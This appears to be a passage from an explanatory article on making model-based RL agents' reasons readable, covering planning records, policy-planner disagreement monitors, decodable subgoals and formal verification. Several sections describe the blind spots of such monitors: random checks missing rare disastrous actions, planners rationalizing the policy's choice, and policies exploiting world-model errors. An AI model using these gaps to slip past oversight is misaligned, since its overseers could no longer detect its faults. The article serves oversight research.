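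This could expose a disagreement between the two models. Suppose the delivery robot takes a long road around a lawn. Its inspectable model predicts that it would slide on 5% of turns on the grass, but its policy was trained in an older version that predicted 30%. An observer who used the inspectable model to interpret the route might conclude that the robot was trying to protect the lawn. The policy's implicit model supports the simpler explanation that the robot learned to avoid sliding and damaging its parcel. If the robot accepted goals of the right kind, the test with ten turns could distinguish the two models. The robot would switch to green at r = 0 if its policy encoded the 5% estimate, and at r = 3 if it encoded the 30% estimate.

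### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have looked for plans in the actor of a Dreamer agent or in MuZero's policy head, the part of its network that outputs action probabilities. The closest work examines world models. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) probed and edited two models of the Atari games Breakout and Pong, and found that they represent the state of the game in a simple form and use that representation. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) decoded MuZero's latent states and found that its predictions became less accurate in longer simulations, although its search could correct for the errors.

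The results on Leela are probably a fair guide to MuZero, since both policy networks learn from search. They are a poorer guide to Dreamer. The Sokoban network's memory was trained on reward, so training could shape it to hold a plan. Dreamer's memory is trained to predict observations and rewards, and its actor has no memory of its own. The actor would have to compute any plan from scratch at each step, or rely on any information about the agent's future in the world model's memory.

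An experiment on Dreamer could go like this:

1. Train a DreamerV3 agent on Sokoban, freeze it, and record where it pushes each box.
2. Train probes to predict those pushes from the actor's hidden layers, from the latent state the actor receives, and from the layers of an untrained actor. The latent state may already predict the pushes to some extent, so the actor's layers would need to make them easier to read before anyone could credit the actor with planning.
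3. Change the actor's representation of a later push and see whether its next move changes. Simply steering the actor at every step, as in the Sokoban study, could force one move after another without involving a plan.
4. Repeat the test with an actor trained in a faulty world model, for example one in which boxes can pass through a certain wall. Then correct the world model without retraining the actor.

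If the actor's internal route still went through the wall after the correction, and editing that route changed its next move, the agent would be acting on an implicit model that no longer matched its inspectable one. If the probes found no route, the actor might be relying on simpler rules, or it might represent its plans in a form that linear probes can't detect.

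## How can an agent be built so that its reasons for acting stay readable?

Instead of searching a finished policy network for hidden plans, designers can build an agent that compares outcomes before it acts and keeps a record of the comparison. They can also give the policy an explicit goal, or test it against a world model before anyone uses it. These designs make different things readable and fail in different ways:

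| Design | What a person can read | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan at every step, with a policy proposing actions | The alternatives and their scores | Time at every decision | The policy's proposals and the critic may largely fix the result |
| Let the policy act, and compare it with an occasional plan | Whether the policy does what planning recommends | A small share of that time | Rare disagreements fall between checks |
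| Give the policy subgoals that decode into images | What the agent is heading for next | A second network to train | The image doesn't show why the agent chose the subgoal |
| Verify the policy against a world model and a written specification | Whether the policy can break a stated rule | Building the model and the specification | Either of them may be wrong |

### Planning at every step

Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, present an agent that has a policy network but chooses its actions by planning. At every step, it samples hundreds of short action sequences, runs them through its world model in latent space, and scores each one:

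score = R(z₀, a₀) + γR(z₁, a₁) + γ²R(z₂, a₂) + γ³Q(z₃, a₃)

R is the predicted reward, and the critic Q estimates the return from the fourth action on. Like PlaNet, the agent then samples again around the best sequences and carries out the first action of the resulting sequence. The policy network generates some of the sequences, as it did in the agent's predecessor in *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2022).

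An observer can store the sequences and their scores, but will learn less from them than from PlaNet's. The world model has no decoder, so the observer can't see the predicted outcomes as images. The agent adds up only three predicted rewards, so most of each score usually comes from the critic, as with Dreamer's returns.

Goh, Yang and Luan (2026), in *Think Fast, Plan Selectively*, measured how much planning contributes on 103 simulated control tasks. They also trained a second network to copy the planner's actions.

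| Tasks | With planning | TD-MPC2's policy alone | Network that copies the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMControl (average return) | 820 | 560 | 623 |
| Meta-World (success) | 84% | 82% | 87% |
| MyoSuite (success) | 40% | 18% | 35% |
| ManiSkill2 (success) | 65% | 48% | 19% |

The ManiSkill2 averages are very uncertain, but the planner clearly matters on DMControl. It also increases the time per decision there from 1.9 to 27.3 milliseconds, which limits the agent to about 37 decisions per second.

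Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control*, measure what planning adds at a single step:

gain = score of the chosen sequence − average score of the policy's proposals

A large gain is evidence that the comparison decided the action. If the gain is close to zero, the agent expected to do about as well by following its policy. When TD-MPC2 learned to make a simulated two-legged walker run, the gain stayed small because the policy was already good. For a humanoid and a dog, the gain kept growing during training.

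BMPC, a successor to TD-MPC2, trains its policy to imitate the plan by minimizing the divergence KL[plan ‖ policy], and it still plans when it acts. Other successors also train the policy to stay close to the plan. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias, 2026) reports that three such agents averaged returns of 899 to 953 on the dog-trot task, compared with 394 for TD-MPC2.

### Comparing the policy with an occasional plan

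Agents may not need to plan at every step. When Goh and colleagues used the planner at every second step and the copying network at the others, the return on DMControl was 813, almost as high as with planning at every step. When they used the planner at only one step in ten, the return fell to 699.

They also built a gate that calls the planner when the latent state is far from those the network usually visits. At one setting, the agent planned at 18% of steps and had a return of 785. When they disturbed the agent with noise, pushes and altered gravity, the gate called the planner at 45% of steps.

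This gate detects only unfamiliar states, so it can miss disagreement between the policy and the planner in familiar ones. In the corridor, the trained policy kept sending the agent to the wrong exit after the edit, even though every square was familiar. To catch such cases, an agent also has to run its planner in some familiar states and compare the result with its policy. Fountas and colleagues calculate a divergence between habit and plan, which is one way to make this comparison.

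Suppose a delivery robot's policy gives "forward" a probability of 0.9 and each turn 0.05. On an open path, the planner gives "forward" 0.8 and each turn 0.1. The divergence is then

0.8 ln(0.8 / 0.9) + 2 × 0.1 ln(0.1 / 0.05) = 0.04 nats

In front of a new flower bed, the planner gives "left" 0.85, "forward" 0.1 and "right" 0.05, and the divergence is 2.19 nats. With a threshold of 0.5 nats, the robot would let the policy continue on the path, but at the flower bed it would hand control to the planner and store the case for a person to review.

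The robot makes 10,000 decisions a day and checks a random 5% of them. If k decisions exceed the threshold, the chance that the checks miss all of them is 0.95ᵏ:

| Disagreements | Chance of missing them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 0.6% |

If the policy disagrees with the planner ten times a day, the robot needs about six days of random checks for a 95% chance of catching at least one case. Even after a day of 500 checks without a disagreement, the true disagreement rate could be as high as 0.6%, or 60 decisions a day. Random checks can find a persistent fault, but they will probably miss a single disastrous action.

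Occasional checks against the planner take little computing time. In the experiments of Goh and colleagues, a plan took about 26 milliseconds and a pass through the copying network about 0.4, so checking 5% of decisions would bring the average to 1.7 milliseconds per decision. The timing of the checks also matters. If the robot takes 20 steps to cross the flower bed, a check at every twentieth step will fall on one of them, while random checks at the same average rate would have a 36% chance of missing all 20.

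The policy and the planner can disagree harmlessly, for example when they choose different routes that are equally good, so the robot should also record how much better the planner's choice scored. BMPC already has most of what such a monitor needs. During training, it replans for 0.8% of the samples it learns from, while similar methods replan for at least 99%, and it uses the divergence between the policy and the planner as its loss.

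### When the plan starts from the policy

Both designs face the objection that the planner may only rationalize what the policy would have done anyway. TD-MPC2's policy influences the plan because it proposes some of the action sequences, the critic estimates the return from following the policy after each sequence ends, and the world model learns from experience the policy helped to collect. Boyalakuntla and colleagues describe this as a closed loop, in which an error in one part can affect the data the agent collects next.

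Suppose the delivery robot's policy has always crossed the garden and never taken the road. A three-step plan reaches only the start of either route, so the critic has to estimate the value of the rest. The stored scores might be 9 for the garden and 4 for the road, but the 4 would come from a critic with no experience of the road. An observer would see a comparison that the road was unlikely to win.

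The large gain on DMControl shows that planning often improves on the policy's choice of action. On Meta-World, planning and the policy alone did about equally well, so we can't tell from the scores whether the planner changed the agent's actions.

Training the policy to imitate the plan makes it more likely that the plan's reasons also explain the policy's actions, because the policy then stores the results of actual comparisons. But it also makes agreement between the plan and the policy less informative, because each has helped to shape the other.

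An agent's reasons are easier to read if it reruns some of its plans without the policy's proposals. If it reaches the same action from broad random sequences, the proposals did not determine the action. If it doesn't, the policy isn't necessarily at fault, since MuZero also played badly when its search ignored the prior. An engineer can also edit the predicted reward for the supposed goal, as in the test described earlier, and see whether the planner changes its action.

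Planning further ahead leaves less to the critic, and the planner can rely on the critic less where it is uncertain. Boyalakuntla and colleagues train several critics and subtract a penalty from the value at the end of each sequence:

adjusted value = Q − ηu

Here u is the standard deviation of the critics' estimates and η sets the size of the penalty. Suppose one sequence ends in a state worth 10 with u = 4, and another in a state worth 9 with u = 0.5. With η = 0.5, the adjusted values are 8 and 8.75, so the second sequence ranks higher. (In their agent, η also grows with u.) Together with two other changes, the penalty raised the average return on a hard balancing task from 98 to 387, but the results varied widely between runs and some other tasks got worse. Critics trained on the same data can also produce similar wrong estimates, so an independent check requires a critic or world model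 trained on different data.

### Subgoals that decode into images

An agent can also act from an amortized policy but give that policy a goal that people can see. Hafner, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels*, built such an agent, Director, by dividing the policy of a Dreamer agent in two. Every eight steps, a manager network picks a goal g, which is a latent state of the world model. A worker network receives the current latent state and the goal, and chooses the actions. If s is the latent state the worker reaches, its reward is

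r = (g · s) / max(‖g‖, ‖s‖)²

which is highest when s equals g. The worker never receives the task's own reward. The manager learns from that reward and a small bonus for reaching new states. Both networks train in imagination, and neither looks ahead when the agent acts.

The world model's decoder turns Director's goals into images. In a maze where Director controlled a four-legged robot, the goals showed first a purple wall halfway along, then the reward object, then the wall behind it. In Crafter, a survival game, they showed more wood and stone in the inventory and, as night fell, a cave or small island to hide in. These images are better evidence of the agent's aims than Dreamer's predicted rewards, because the worker receives the goal as input and has learned to reach it. Director needed 20% more computing time than DreamerV2, but it learned to solve all four test mazes, while DreamerV2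 solved only the smallest.

The images don't show why the manager chose a goal, since the manager is itself an amortized policy. They also show a complete scene without indicating which part matters. For a walking robot, the images showed a body leaning forward, but Hafner and colleagues think the goals probably also specified a high speed, which a still image can't show.

The manager learns which outputs lead to reward, but not that those outputs stand for states. So it could settle on a goal that the worker never reaches, because trying to reach it moves the robot in a useful direction. An observer should check whether the worker reaches its goals and what it does if it starts at one.

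Hafner and colleagues also tried giving the worker the task reward. This closed the remaining gap to DreamerV2 on standard tasks, but it makes the agent harder to read, because the worker can then earn reward by departing from the goal in the image.

Later agents make more of the hierarchy visible or choose subgoals differently. *DHP* (2025) divides a task into a tree of subgoals, so an observer can see long-term and short-term goals together. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), from Meta and several universities, finds subgoals by search. One planner searches for a sequence of large steps that ends as close as possible to a goal image, and a second searches for actions that reach the first of those steps. The system has no policy network whose choices could be rationalized after the fact. An observer can read the goal, the decoded subgoal, and the predicted distances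 used to choose between alternatives. With both planners, a real robot arm succeeded 70% of the time at picking up a cup and placing it elsewhere. With a single planner it never succeeded, because the arm has to move away from the goal position first.

Designers still have good reasons to amortize this search too. *Learning Goal-Conditioned Subgoals through Frozen Hierarchical World Models* (Xiang and Liu, 2026) replaced the upper planner with a small network that produces a subgoal without search. Success rates rose by 19 to 36 percentage points on three benchmarks and stayed the same on the fourth, while choosing subgoals became more than 100 times faster. An observer could still decode the subgoal, but the agent would no longer have a record of the alternatives it rejected.

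### Verifying the policy before use

For some purposes, people don't need to understand an agent's policy or know its reasons if they can prove that its actions will stay within certain limits. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework with three parts. A world model describes how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. For the delivery robot, the specification might be that the chance of driving over any flowers in an hour stays below 0.1%.

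Much depends on the quality of the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options from level 0, with no world model, to level 5, where the specification must hold in every possible world. Dreamer's world model would be at level 1, a trained black-box simulator, while level 3 requires a causal model that human experts have fully audited. Verifying a Dreamer policy in its own world model would also miss any errors in that model that the policy had learned to exploit.

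If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a proof covering n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000.

Critics doubt that the guarantees would mean much. Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the framework only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. A co-author of the proposal answers in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the model needn't be exact, as long as it never rules out something that can happen. For example, a model of wet grass could allow the robot's wheels to slide anywhere from 0 to 30 centimetres. The proof would then hold for every slide in that range, but the robot might have to avoid some safe paths.

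The reply also suggests monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a simpler controller if observations depart from the model. The verifier might then only need to prove that this backup controller could recover the system from any state reachable in the next few steps. The reply acknowledges that how far ahead such proofs can reach is an open question.

This is a strong argument for verifying limited systems with good backups, but a proof about outcomes, like a forecast, doesn't show what the agent is aiming for. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a rule that does concern the agent's beliefs, that an AI should never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. Verifying that rule would require extracting the AI's beliefs, which they say is difficult for black-box models.

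### Robots that check their imagined futures

Some robots already monitor themselves by comparing predictions with observations. In *When to Trust Imagination*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a small verifier to a world-action model that predicts 64 actions and the matching future frames. As the robot moves, the verifier compares the latest camera image with the predicted frames, the remaining actions and the instruction. If the verifier's confidence falls below 0.5, the robot replans. Each check takes 15 milliseconds.

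In RoboTwin's randomized scenes, the robot succeeded 88.2% of the time, up from 85.7% with the original model, and made 69% fewer plans. Most of the improvement in success came from retraining the model on longer sequences, since the retrained model reached 87.4% when it carried out all 64 actions without checks. On six tasks with a real robot, the checks raised success by 13 percentage points over the same fixed schedule.

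In *Seeing Through the Illusion*, Ahmed, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues (2026) check the prediction before the robot moves. Their method, WISE, generates four candidates, each with an action chunk and an imagined video. A separate network estimates from the video which actions would produce the motion it shows, and WISE compares these with the proposed actions:

consistency = ½ exp(−L) + ½G

L is the average difference between the two sets of movements, in standard deviations, and G is the share of steps in which they agree on whether the gripper is open. WISE adds one score for how smooth and feasible the actions are and another for how much progress the last imagined frame shows. The robot then carries out the candidate with the highest total.

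On ten tasks from the RoboLab benchmark, this raised success from 3 in 50 attempts to 12 in 50. Choosing by consistency alone gave 8 successes in 50, and choosing by progress alone gave 10. Across 2,000 attempts on LIBERO, success rose from 75.1% to 78.3%. Attempts took about three and a half times as long.

Both systems were built for reliability, and their gains are not evidence about what a robot is trying to do. The verifier learned from action sequences that worked or failed, so low confidence means the current plan will probably fail. A high consistency score means the video and the actions describe the same motion, so the coffee-carrying robot could generate a video of a spill, make the exact motion that causes it, and get a perfect score. The check does make the video a better guide to how the robot will move next.

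WISE's progress score tells an observer more about the robot's reasons, because it ranks the candidates by their predicted results. Without it, the robot would have chosen differently in nearly half of its decisions. An observer can use the scores to explain why the robot preferred one candidate to the other three, but not why the model, which had learned to forecast, proposed those four.
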